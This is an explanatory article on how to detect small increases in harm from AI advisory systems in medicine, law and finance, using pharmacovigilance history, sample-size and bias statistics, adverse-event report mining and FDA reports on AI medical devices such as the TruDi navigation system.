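# Detecting subtle harm from AI systems where bad outcomes are already common

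## Why is harm hard to see when bad outcomes are already common?

Some patients die, some tenants lose in court and some borrowers default whatever anyone does. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises doctors, lawyers or lenders makes these outcomes slightly more frequent, the extra cases look like all the others, and the increase appears only in comparisons across many cases. Subtle harm of this kind is a long-standing problem in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. A medicine can make heart attacks more frequent without any single case showing that the medicine caused it. Drug-safety researchers have worked on methods for comparing many cases since the 1960s, and since about 2020 some medical researchers have proposed applying those methods to AI.

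### A conspicuous harm and a hidden one

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors around 1960 also prescribed for morning sickness. Taken early in pregnancy, it stunted or destroyed the fetus's limbs. According to EDSITEment, a teaching site of the US National Endowment for the Humanities, the Australian obstetrician William McBride delivered two babies three weeks apart in 1961 with almost the same damage, which was worse than any he had seen in seven years of practice. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz was investigating similar cases. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new pattern of defects in 0.17% of all newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not become more common. According to teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh, 41 of the 46 mothers they counted had taken the drug.

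The two limb defects most typical of thalidomide are normally very rare. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* (Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen and colleagues, 2022) cites worldwide figures that come to about 2 per 100,000 births. Hamburg had 170 per 100,000, some eighty times as many, though the comparison is rough because Lenz and Knapp also counted babies whose ears were missing. In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* (2003), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke attributes the discovery to the defect being visually striking and almost unheard of. Even so, recognition came late. In *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, the drug-safety researcher Hershel Jick (2008) gives an estimate of 9,000 affected babies before doctors understood the cause.

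A painkiller that gives some of its users heart attacks can be hard to identify, because many older people have heart attacks anyway and nothing about an extra one shows that the drug caused it. Drazen (2005) discussed this problem in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, after trials had linked a whole class of painkillers to heart attacks and other cardiovascular harm. One of them, rofecoxib, had left the market the year before. Drazen wrote that reports from doctors make it possible to notice a rise in something rare, such as sudden liver failure, but that a rise in heart attacks or strokes is "much more difficult" to detect and matters far more for public health.

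In 1977, Jick explained that whether anyone notices a drug causing an illness depends on how often the illness occurs without the drug and how often the drug causes it. Doctors may spot the connection without a planned study if the illness is rare and the drug causes it often. If the illness is common and the drug rarely causes it, observational studies can miss the effect, and so can randomised trials unless they are very large.

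Harm can also be mistaken for the original problem. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, point to side effects that look just like the disease being treated. Drugs for irregular heartbeat can themselves cause irregular heartbeat, and a doctor who sees it will naturally blame the patient's condition. Similarly, an AI legal adviser could weaken cases that were already weak, and the losses might be blamed on the cases themselves.

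### Five cases in 105

Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 cases and 105 of them end badly, when 100 would have ended badly without it.

- The **base rate** is how often the bad outcome happens without the product in question, here 100 per 1,000, or 10%.
- The **excess risk** is the risk with the product minus the base rate, here 5 per 1,000, or half a percentage point.
- The **relative risk** (RR) is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, here 105/100 = 1.05. A relative risk of 1 means no difference.

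The share of the bad outcomes that are due to the AI is the excess divided by the total, (105 − 100)/105. Dividing the top and the bottom by 100, the number expected without the AI, gives the general formula:

(RR − 1)/RR = 0.05/1.05 ≈ 4.8%

So five of the 105 bad outcomes are due to the AI, but nobody can tell which five. Someone who blamed the AI for all of them would be wrong about 95 times in a hundred. In Hamburg, where the ratio was eighty, the same calculation gives the share of cases due to thalidomide as 79/80, or about 99%. A doctor there who blamed the drug for every baby with these defects would have been wrong about one time in a hundred.

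The five extra bad outcomes are a net figure. An AI adviser that prevents ten bad outcomes and causes fifteen others also raises the total from 100 to 105, but it has caused 15 of the 105, or 14%. The formula gives the share of *extra* bad outcomes, which equals the share the AI caused only if it prevented none. Total counts can't show whether it prevented any. For simplicity, what follows assumes it prevented none.

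Reviewing the files of cases that went wrong, usually an institution's first step when it worries about a product, breaks down here even when the expert reviewers are careful. Many professional decisions are judgement calls on which competent people differ, and an AI can give a reasonable answer every time while still leaning towards one end of the reasonable range. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, an AI adviser sends home 100 whom the doctors would have admitted without it. All 100 are borderline, and plenty of good doctors would have discharged them too. If going home raises each one's risk of dying by five percentage points, about five more people die. A panel reading those five files will find discharges that its own members might have made. The extra deaths result from the AI's lean towards discharge, which is a property of all 1,000 decisions taken together.

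Suppose reviewers examine 105 bad outcomes, of which the AI caused five and the other 100 would have happened anyway. Some oddity in the AI's advice appears in 60% of the cases it caused and 30% of the others. Reviewers who flag every case with the oddity will flag three of the five and 30 of the 100, so a flagged case has only about a 9% chance of being one the AI caused. If every output looks defensible, reviewers don't have even this clue, and the chance for any case they pick is 4.8%.

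More likely, the reviewers will flag nothing. For each file, they will conclude that the illness or the weak evidence probably explains the result, and each time that is the best guess. The AI is the more likely cause of a given bad outcome only when the relative risk (RR) is above 2, because only then does (RR − 1)/RR exceed one half. At a relative risk of 1.05, a sensible panel would clear the AI in all 105 cases. Adding up those verdicts to conclude that the AI did no harm would be a mistake, because about 5 of the 105 outcomes would not have happened without it.

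Drug safety does have a strong test for single cases. The doctor stops the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, or gives it again to see whether the symptom returns. This works for a rash but not for a death, and a court will not retry a case to test what influenced the first decision. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes this test and suggests a substitute for AI, which is to run the system again under the same conditions and try to reproduce the error. That helps find software faults, but it can show only whether the system would give the same advice again, not how the patient would have fared on different advice. In the example, there was also no evident error to reproduce.

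### From pharmacovigilance to algorithmovigilance

Jick recalls that until the mid-1960s, nearly all information about the safety of marketed drugs consisted of anecdotes and clinical opinion. After thalidomide, governments in North America and Europe set up agencies to collect spontaneous reports, in which clinicians, users, patients or manufacturers describe harm they suspect a drug caused. Britain's system is called the Yellow Card. These reports have led to several drugs being withdrawn. But someone has to suspect a drug before they report it, and a heart attack in a 75-year-old is unlikely to raise suspicion because heart attacks are already common at that age.

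In the second stage, starting in 1966, Jick's group in Boston placed specially trained nurses on hospital wards to record every drug each patient received and every medical event that followed, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. By 1982 the programme had covered about 70,000 patients, and some 40 hospitals in seven countries had used the design. Such records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, as well as those who fell ill without taking it. They therefore provide a comparison group, meaning similar cases handled without the product. Measuring subtle harm requires such a group to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

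The trials that regulators require before approval can miss this kind of harm. According to Stricker and Psaty, they mostly enrol fairly healthy people with a single disease, leave out children, pregnant women and the elderly, end before slow harms develop, and reveal little about drugs in combination. They are also small, usually with no more than about 3,000 participants, according to Balendran and colleagues. Trials of that size can miss small increases in common side effects as well as rare side effects. With 1,500 people in each group and the rates from the example, one would expect 150 bad outcomes against 157 or 158, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large more often than not. Drazen points to what the trials were designed to study. After the first warning signs about the painkillers, their manufacturers ran new trials to test the drugs' benefits for other conditions, and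 monitored participants' hearts only as a secondary aim.

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then headed the Regenstrief Institute, proposed treating algorithms in the same way. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*, he first spoke of "algorithmovigilance" at a research meeting, when someone asked how health systems would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He published the idea in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024) repeats the commentary's definition, which covers the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. According to the Regenstrief Institute, Embí argued for monitoring algorithms after testing because their performance changes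 with new data, settings and ways of using them, so a helpful algorithm can become harmful.

Balendran and colleagues borrowed five practices from drug safety for AI systems: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, assessment of causes, and publication of known side effects. They noted that the analogy is imperfect because an AI system's performance depends on the workflow and surrounding software as well as on the patient, and because developers can update it far more easily than a manufacturer can change a drug.

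Only the first of the five can catch subtle harm, and only if the evaluation compares patient outcomes. The other four deal mainly with harms someone has already noticed. According to the same authors, most existing monitoring of AI consists of statistical tests for changes in error rates or in the incoming data. These tests are useful, but an AI adviser's accuracy can hold steady while the people who rely on it make slightly worse decisions.

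Practice lags well behind the proposal. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals do somewhat better. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 58.1% of a national US sample did some monitoring in 2024. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for empirical work on clinical AI after development and found 18 studies, few of which monitored a system in live use. They call the evidence base for algorithmovigilance thin.

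Efforts to apply medicine's monitoring methods to AI outside hospitals have begun with incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes medical adverse event reporting as a model for AI in general. Such reporting would catch unusual harms, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, but miss additional cases of common ones, such as heart attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) is better suited to subtle harm because it proposes comparing the behaviour of deployed systems with separate baselines for different age groups. But its alert rule gives more weight to the severity of incidents than to their number, so it is poorly suited to detecting a rise from 100 to 105 cases that are no more severe than before.

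### What medicine, law and finance have in common

Balendran and colleagues say that their ideas apply beyond health care. For subtle harm, this is because bad outcomes in medicine, law and finance are all common enough that a few more do not stand out. Intensive-care patients die, one side loses most contested lawsuits, and every lender expects some defaults. Each bad outcome also has an explanation that does not involve the AI, such as a patient's severe illness, a tenant's lack of a written lease or a borrower's job loss. Because these explanations are usually true, it is hard to notice the cases where the AI was responsible.

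A small excess can still cause a lot of harm, because one AI system may advise on a very large number of cases. A system that caused five extra bad outcomes per 1,000 cases would cause 9,000 over 1.8 million cases, the same as Jick's figure for thalidomide.

The results also come late. A patient may die weeks after the advice, a lawsuit can take a year or more to reach judgment, and a borrower may default in the third year of a loan. Meanwhile, the system keeps advising new people in the same way, or its developer replaces it, in which case the first outcomes come from a version no longer in use.

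## How many cases does it take to detect a small increase in harm?

Detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 10% to 10.5% takes about 57,700 cases with the AI and another 57,700 without it. If a rare outcome doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change takes about 235,000 cases in each group. Both numbers come from a standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

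Here n is the number of cases in each group, p₁ is the risk without the product and p₂ is the risk with it. The formula assumes that the groups are alike apart from the product and that each case's outcome is independent of the others. Both assumptions often fail.

### What the parts of the formula mean

Even if the AI has no effect, two groups will rarely have exactly the same rate of bad outcomes. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance produces. It equals √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the underlying rates of bad outcomes in the two groups and n is the number of cases in each group. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

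The 1.96 limits false alarms. A difference counts as detected only if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. When the product has no effect, chance produces a gap that large 5% of the time.

The 0.84 sets the statistical power, which is the chance that the test detects a harm of a given size if the harm is real. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall below the 1.96 threshold about half the time, and the test would miss the harm. To detect the harm 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, list a 5% significance level and 80% power among the conventional choices.

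For the rise from 10% to 10.5%, each group needs 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.094)/0.005² ≈ 57,700 cases. At that size, the group without the AI would have about 5,770 bad outcomes and the group with it about 6,060.

Large differences take far fewer cases to detect. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the same formula to plan its survey, with expected failure rates in quality tests of 12.3% for one kind of supplier and 28.2% for another, and calculated that 97 samples per group would be enough. Small differences need many more cases because the formula divides by the square of the difference. As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the difference quadruples the sample, so a rise from 10% to 10.25% would take about 228,000 cases per group.

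A study with 1,500 people in each group, as in the earlier example, would detect the rise from 10% to 10.5% only about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm if the product were harmless. A hospital that ran this comparison and found "no significant difference" would have learned almost nothing about a harm of this size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), a paper on tests for changes in the data that AI systems receive, gives the rule that the absence of an alarm is uninformative if the power to detect the smallest change that matters is below 80%.

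A test with 80% power still misses one real harm in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, recommends at least 95% power because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Using 95% power changes the 0.84 in the formula to 1.645 and raises the number of cases needed from 57,700 to about 95,600.

### A high base rate makes the test easier

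It would be natural to think that a high base rate makes a small increase harder to detect statistically. For a given relative risk, the opposite is true:

| Risk without the product | Cases per group to detect a relative risk of 1.05 | Cases per group to detect a relative risk of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,700 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64 million | 235,000 |

The ability to detect a small increase in harm depends mostly on the number of bad outcomes, not the number of cases. Among 57,700 cases, a base rate of 10% gives 5,770 bad outcomes, and a 5% increase adds nearly 290. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of cases gives about six, and a 5% increase adds less than a third of one. Detecting the increase takes roughly 6,000 bad outcomes in the comparison group at either base rate.

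Tests of AI models for harmful answers have the same property. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, and asks how strongly this favours a low rate of harmful answers over one twice as high. The result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14 if the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they are 0.05% and 0.1%.

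So when bad outcomes are common, a small relative increase is harder to spot in single cases but easier to detect by counting. For example, doctors had used corticosteroids for head injury for more than 30 years, and a 1997 review suggested that the drugs cut the risk of death by one or two percent. *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days* (2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned 10,008 patients to the drug or a placebo. Within two weeks, 21.1% of those on the drug had died, against 17.9% of the others, a relative risk of 1.18. By the formula, detecting a difference of that size takes about 2,400 patients per group, and the trial had about twice that. The excess made up about 15% of the deaths among treated patients, so judging the deaths one by one would not have revealed it.

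### More data do not remove bias

Researchers could trust the relative risk of 1.18 in the head-injury trial because the drug was assigned at random. Most institutions that adopt an AI system will instead compare the cases where it was used with whatever other cases they have, and the two groups may differ from the start. For example, doctors might consult the AI mainly about difficult patients.

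Suppose the AI does no harm at all, so the true relative risk is 1.00, but the patients in the comparison group are 5% healthier. Their risk of a bad outcome is 9.5%, while the AI's patients have a risk of 10%. The comparison will then tend towards a relative risk of 10/9.5, or about 1.05, however many cases it includes. Adding cases only makes the wrong answer look more certain:

| Cases per group | Typical 95% confidence interval for the relative risk | Chance of a false alarm |
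|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.97 to 1.15 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 1.02 to 1.08 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.04 to 1.06 | almost 100% |

A confidence interval accounts for chance error but not for bias, and a larger sample reduces only chance error. With a million cases per group, the interval is so narrow that even a small bias can make it exclude the true effect. Bias can also hide a real harm. If the comparison group were sicker and so had a 5% higher risk to begin with, an AI that raised the risk from 10% to 10.5% would appear to make no difference.

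Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that when the bias stays constant, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes an example, a very large survey run through Facebook whose confidence intervals were tiny and had almost no chance of being near the true figure.

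A 5% bias is modest in drug research. *Methylphenidate and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases* (Berthod, Loppinet and colleagues, 2026) compared about 212,000 French users of a drug for attention deficit disorder with three times as many non-users. As a check, the researchers looked at 26 conditions they did not expect the drug to affect, such as appendicitis and hernia. Even after they adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, 13 of the 26 were significantly more common among users, and none was significantly less common.

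An institution that gives the AI to everyone at once may have only the previous year's cases for comparison. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of comparison on a flu vaccine, using outcomes the vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe. The false-alarm rate was 18% instead of the intended 5%, even after they corrected for repeated testing over time.

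*Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on how much bias a study of patient records may have before researchers should distrust it. At that limit, bias alone can make a true relative risk of 1 look like anything from 0.54 to 1.85, so a study can meet the limit and still be useless for detecting a relative risk of 1.05. In the paper's test of 11,716 comparisons where the drugs should have made no difference, the average bias exceeded the limit. It fell to zero among the 13.9% of comparisons that passed all the paper's checks, so good methods can help a great deal.

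Some researchers have suggested how large an effect must be before bias is unlikely to explain it. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, put the threshold at a ratio of 10, and note that ratios of around 2 had misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene. *False alarms and pseudo-epidemics* (2012) gives a lower threshold of 2 to 3 for studies that follow groups of people over time. These are rules of thumb, and a well-designed study can justify trust in a smaller effect. Still, by either threshold, an ordinary comparison provides weak evidence of harm if it finds a relative risk of 1.05, and weak evidence of safety if it finds 1.00.

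### Cases from the same place resemble one another

Outcomes from the same hospital or court tend to be alike, because one hospital admits sicker patients than another and one judge may rule for landlords more often than a colleague does. Each additional case from the same place therefore adds less information than a case from a new place. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between places.

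If some hospitals use the AI for every patient and others for none, the comparison needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same hospital. Suppose each hospital contributes 500 patients and ρ is 0.01. At an average death rate of 10%, this means that hospitals typically differ from the average by about three percentage points. The factor is then 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, so each group needs about 346,000 patients from nearly 700 hospitals, instead of 57,700 patients.

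Such values of ρ are realistic. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* analysed 1.29 million admissions to 132 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, where 10.3% of patients died in hospital, and found values from 0.008 to 0.022. Jawad, Prevost and Gale (2026), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, found only 0.0054 for survival among newborns in English and Welsh neonatal units, but with about 2,047 babies per unit, even that value would give a factor of about 12.

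Collecting more cases from the same hospitals soon stops helping, because no number of patients from one hospital can provide more information than 1/ρ independent patients. If ρ is 0.01, that limit is 100 patients per hospital, and the 1.29 million admissions would provide only as much information as about 13,000 independent ones in a comparison of some units with others.

Comparing cases with and without the AI inside each hospital needs far fewer cases, because stable differences between hospitals cancel out. A hospital can also alternate between periods with and without the AI. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes the PEPTIC trial, which compared two types of stomach-acid drug in critically ill adults by having each intensive care unit use one type and then the other. If units are equal in size and the correlations are what the trial's planners assumed, alternating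 cuts the factor from about 12 to about 4. Even so, PEPTIC was the largest trial they considered feasible, and they designed it to detect a fall in deaths from 15% to 12.6%, a relative change about three times as large as a rise from 10% to 10.5%.

People who test AI models often overestimate how precise their results are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Underestimating standard errors by that much makes a sample look roughly three to six times as large as it is.

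### When the harm falls on only a few cases

An AI system may be harmless for most people and dangerous for a few. Suppose an AI adviser doubles the risk of death for patients on dialysis, who make up 2% of the total, and has no effect on anyone else. If the base rate is 10% for dialysis patients and for everyone else, the overall risk rises to 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 10.2%. The overall relative risk is 1.02, and detecting it takes about 356,000 patients per group.

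Among dialysis patients alone, the risk rises from 10% to 20%, and about 200 patients per group are enough to detect the increase. A hospital system would need about 10,000 patients per group to find that many on dialysis, about one thirty-sixth of the number needed for the overall comparison. A relative risk of 2 is also much harder to explain by bias than one of 1.02.

Testing a subgroup works only if the records identify the patients at higher risk. Suppose they show only "kidney disease", which covers 10% of patients, one in five of them on dialysis. The relative risk in this wider group is 1.2, and detecting it takes about 3,800 patients with kidney disease per group, or 38,000 patients per group overall. That is still far fewer than the 356,000 needed when all patients are analyzed together. If the harm affects all patients equally, though, dividing them into subgroups only weakens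 each test.

Usually nobody knows in advance which subgroups to check, and testing many of them produces false alarms. If the AI is harmless and a hospital tests 50 separate subgroups at the usual 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 92%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Berthod and colleagues ran three tests, so they required a p-value below 0.017. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

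With 50 subgroups, the threshold is 0.001, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29. Detecting the doubled risk then takes about 430 dialysis patients per group instead of 200, or about 21,000 patients per group overall. Even with 1,000 subgroups, about 600 dialysis patients per group would be enough. When the harm is large and concentrated, the number of affected patients needed therefore stays fairly small even after correcting for a wide search.

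The correction must count every test, including those that found nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons a user runs, not just the ones the user might want to report. It offers the Holm correction, a somewhat less strict version of Bonferroni, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

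Such corrections can also hide real problems. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared groups of breast cancer patients on outcomes that should not have differed between them. Four of 18 tests had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one on average. None remained significant after the Holm correction, but the researchers could not rule out that the groups really did differ. For safety studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using lenient corrections and publishing both the original and the corrected p-values. A hospital could then test a suspicious subgroup on new patients. Because that would be a single test, about 200 dialysis patients per group would again be enough.

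## What can reports of individual harms reveal?

A database of spontaneous reports contains cases in which someone suspected a product of causing harm. It provides no comparison group because it leaves out people who used the product without trouble. Regulators still search these databases because they cover a very wide range of medicines and can reveal rare, unusual injuries. The reports now accumulating on AI systems also lack a comparison group.

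### How regulators search the reports

The three largest databases belong to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, describe the methods for searching them. Since the databases do not show how many people took each drug, analysts compare reports with other reports. They ask whether an event, such as a heart attack, makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs. Each combination of a drug and an event gives a two-by-two table:

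| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the reports on other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose 60 of a drug's 1,000 reports concern heart attacks, compared with 50,000 of the 1,000,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 6% and 5%, so the ratio is 1.2. Under a common rule of thumb, a drug and an event count as a signal only if the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports. Analysts who follow this rule would not flag the heart attacks.

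Now suppose that 5 of the drug's 1,000 reports concern a rare injury, which appears in 50 of the 1,000,000 other reports. The shares are 0.5% and 0.005%, a ratio of 100. Five reports of a rare injury therefore stand out far more than 60 reports of a common one. Tan and colleagues swap drug and event in the ratio, which gives 91 for the rare injury and 1.21 for the common one and leads to the same conclusions.

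Analysts find the 95% confidence interval by multiplying and dividing the ratio by exp(1.96 × √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]). The interval for the heart attacks runs from 0.94 to 1.53, which includes 1, so chance could explain the excess. The interval for the rare injury runs from 40 to 250.

Even if doctors reported every event equally often, the ratio for a drug that made heart attacks 5% more frequent would settle near 1.05 as reports accumulated, well below the threshold of 2. An analyst who instead checked only whether the confidence interval excluded 1 would need about 30,000 reports on the drug to have a 50% chance of detecting the increase.

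### Why small counts need correcting

A large database covers thousands of drugs and thousands of events, so many combinations have almost no reports. For each combination, analysts calculate how many reports they would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. They multiply the drug's total reports by the event's share of all reports in the database. If they expect 0.01 reports and find one, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. But if a million combinations each had an expected count of 0.01, chance alone would give about 10,000 of them at least one report, and so a ratio of 100 or more.

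Bayesian methods guard against this by combining the count with a prior, which is an assumption about the true ratio that the analyst makes before looking at the count. In the simplest example that Tan and colleagues give, the prior has an average of 1, meaning no connection. The estimate is then:

shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

For one report against 0.01 expected, this is 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. Adding a half to both numbers changes the ratio a great deal when the counts are small and hardly at all when they are large:

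| | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Probability that the true ratio is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single report | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 80% |
| The rare injury | 5 | 0.055 | 91 | 9.9 | over 99.9% |
| The heart attacks | 60 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 91% |

The raw ratio for the rare injury is 91 here, not 100, because the expected count comes from the whole database, including the drug's own reports. If analysts require a probability of at least 95%, only the rare injury counts as a signal.

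Analysts usually estimate the prior from the database itself. The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, one of the best-known methods, assumes a large group of combinations with true ratios near 1 and a small group with higher ratios. It then fits both groups to all the counts at once.

Other methods use simulation to correct for the number of comparisons. For each drug, the analyst finds the event with the strongest excess of reports, then generates many artificial databases with the same totals but no connection between the drug and any event. The real excess counts as a signal only if it is stronger than the strongest excess in, say, 95% of the artificial databases.

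### Who reports, and why

These corrections account for chance but not for people's reasons for reporting, which matter more when the ratio is close to 1.

Many harms never reach a database. If doctors reported one in ten events of every kind for every drug, the shares and the ratio would not change. But doctors mostly report events that they suspect a drug caused. A drug might cause 100 cases of liver failure and 100 extra heart attacks. If doctors reported half of these liver failures but only one in a hundred of these heart attacks, the database would contain 50 reports of liver failure and one report of a heart attack that the drug caused.

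Publicity can produce a signal where there is no harm. In the heart-attack example, analysts would have expected about 50 reports and found 60. A newspaper article could account for the difference by prompting ten doctors to each report a heart attack they would not otherwise have reported. The rare injury is much less prone to this error, because publicity could produce a ratio of 100 only by making doctors a hundred times as likely to report the injury for this drug as for others.

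A drug's other side effects also change the ratio. If the same drug led to another 1,000 reports, all of skin rashes, heart attacks would make up 60 of its 2,000 reports, or 3%. The ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, as if the drug protected the heart, even though its effect on the heart had not changed.

Analysts can compare shares without knowing how many people use a product, but this comparison hides any problem that increases every kind of harm equally. If a product became twice as likely to cause each kind of event, each would keep the same share of its reports and the ratios would not change. To notice the change, analysts would have to divide the number of reports by the number of uses. For these reasons, Tan and colleagues say that such databases can show associations between drugs and events but cannot establish that a drug caused the harm.

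### What reports on AI medical devices show

Makers of medical devices in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of such reports on devices that use AI. It links 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

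Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% contradicts their own breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories contain 776 of the 943 reports, so four devices can account for at most 82%. Even at 82%, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

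The concentration does not show that the two products are unusually dangerous. According to the study, nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two makers may be more diligent about reporting. The study also describes a remote patient-monitoring system that had only two reports. In both, users said the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again.

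The place where the event happened is missing from all 943 reports, and from 90.1% of reports on medical devices in general. The date is missing from 32% of the 943. Without places and dates, an analyst cannot tell whether a fault occurred mainly in one hospital or began after a software update.

Only two of the 943 reports concern deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter. In one, the user's spouse called to report the death, but it later emerged that the device had nothing to do with it. The other describes a user with many health problems and gives no indication that the device was involved. Someone who simply counted the reports would therefore attribute two deaths to AI devices, though neither report gives a reason to blame the device. Other reports describe human mistakes as device faults. In one, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment.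 The maker reported an injury, but its investigation found that an analyst, not the software, had made the error.

Some of the most important faults of AI systems would never prompt a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is badly wrong, because 70 are healthy when about 20 should have been. If each patient has a different doctor, each of those 70 doctors sees only a single error that the device had allowed for, and so has no reason to report it.

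*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on how much such reporting misses. The researchers searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's reports and in safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, yet 22 of these had been recalled. Those 22 make up about half of the 43 recalls in the study.

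Reports and notices are informative when they exist. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. Part of this link is automatic, since a safety notice often announces the correction of a known fault. A recall is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a manufacturer can find a fault through its own tests before it hurts anyone. Still, the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

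### TruDi: from eight reports to at least 100

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, which sold the system and was then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it was adding machine learning to the software. The FDA had received eight reports on TruDi in the roughly three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, found at least 100 reports since the change. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their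 injuries.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, cannot by themselves establish blame, and sometimes describe the same incident more than once.

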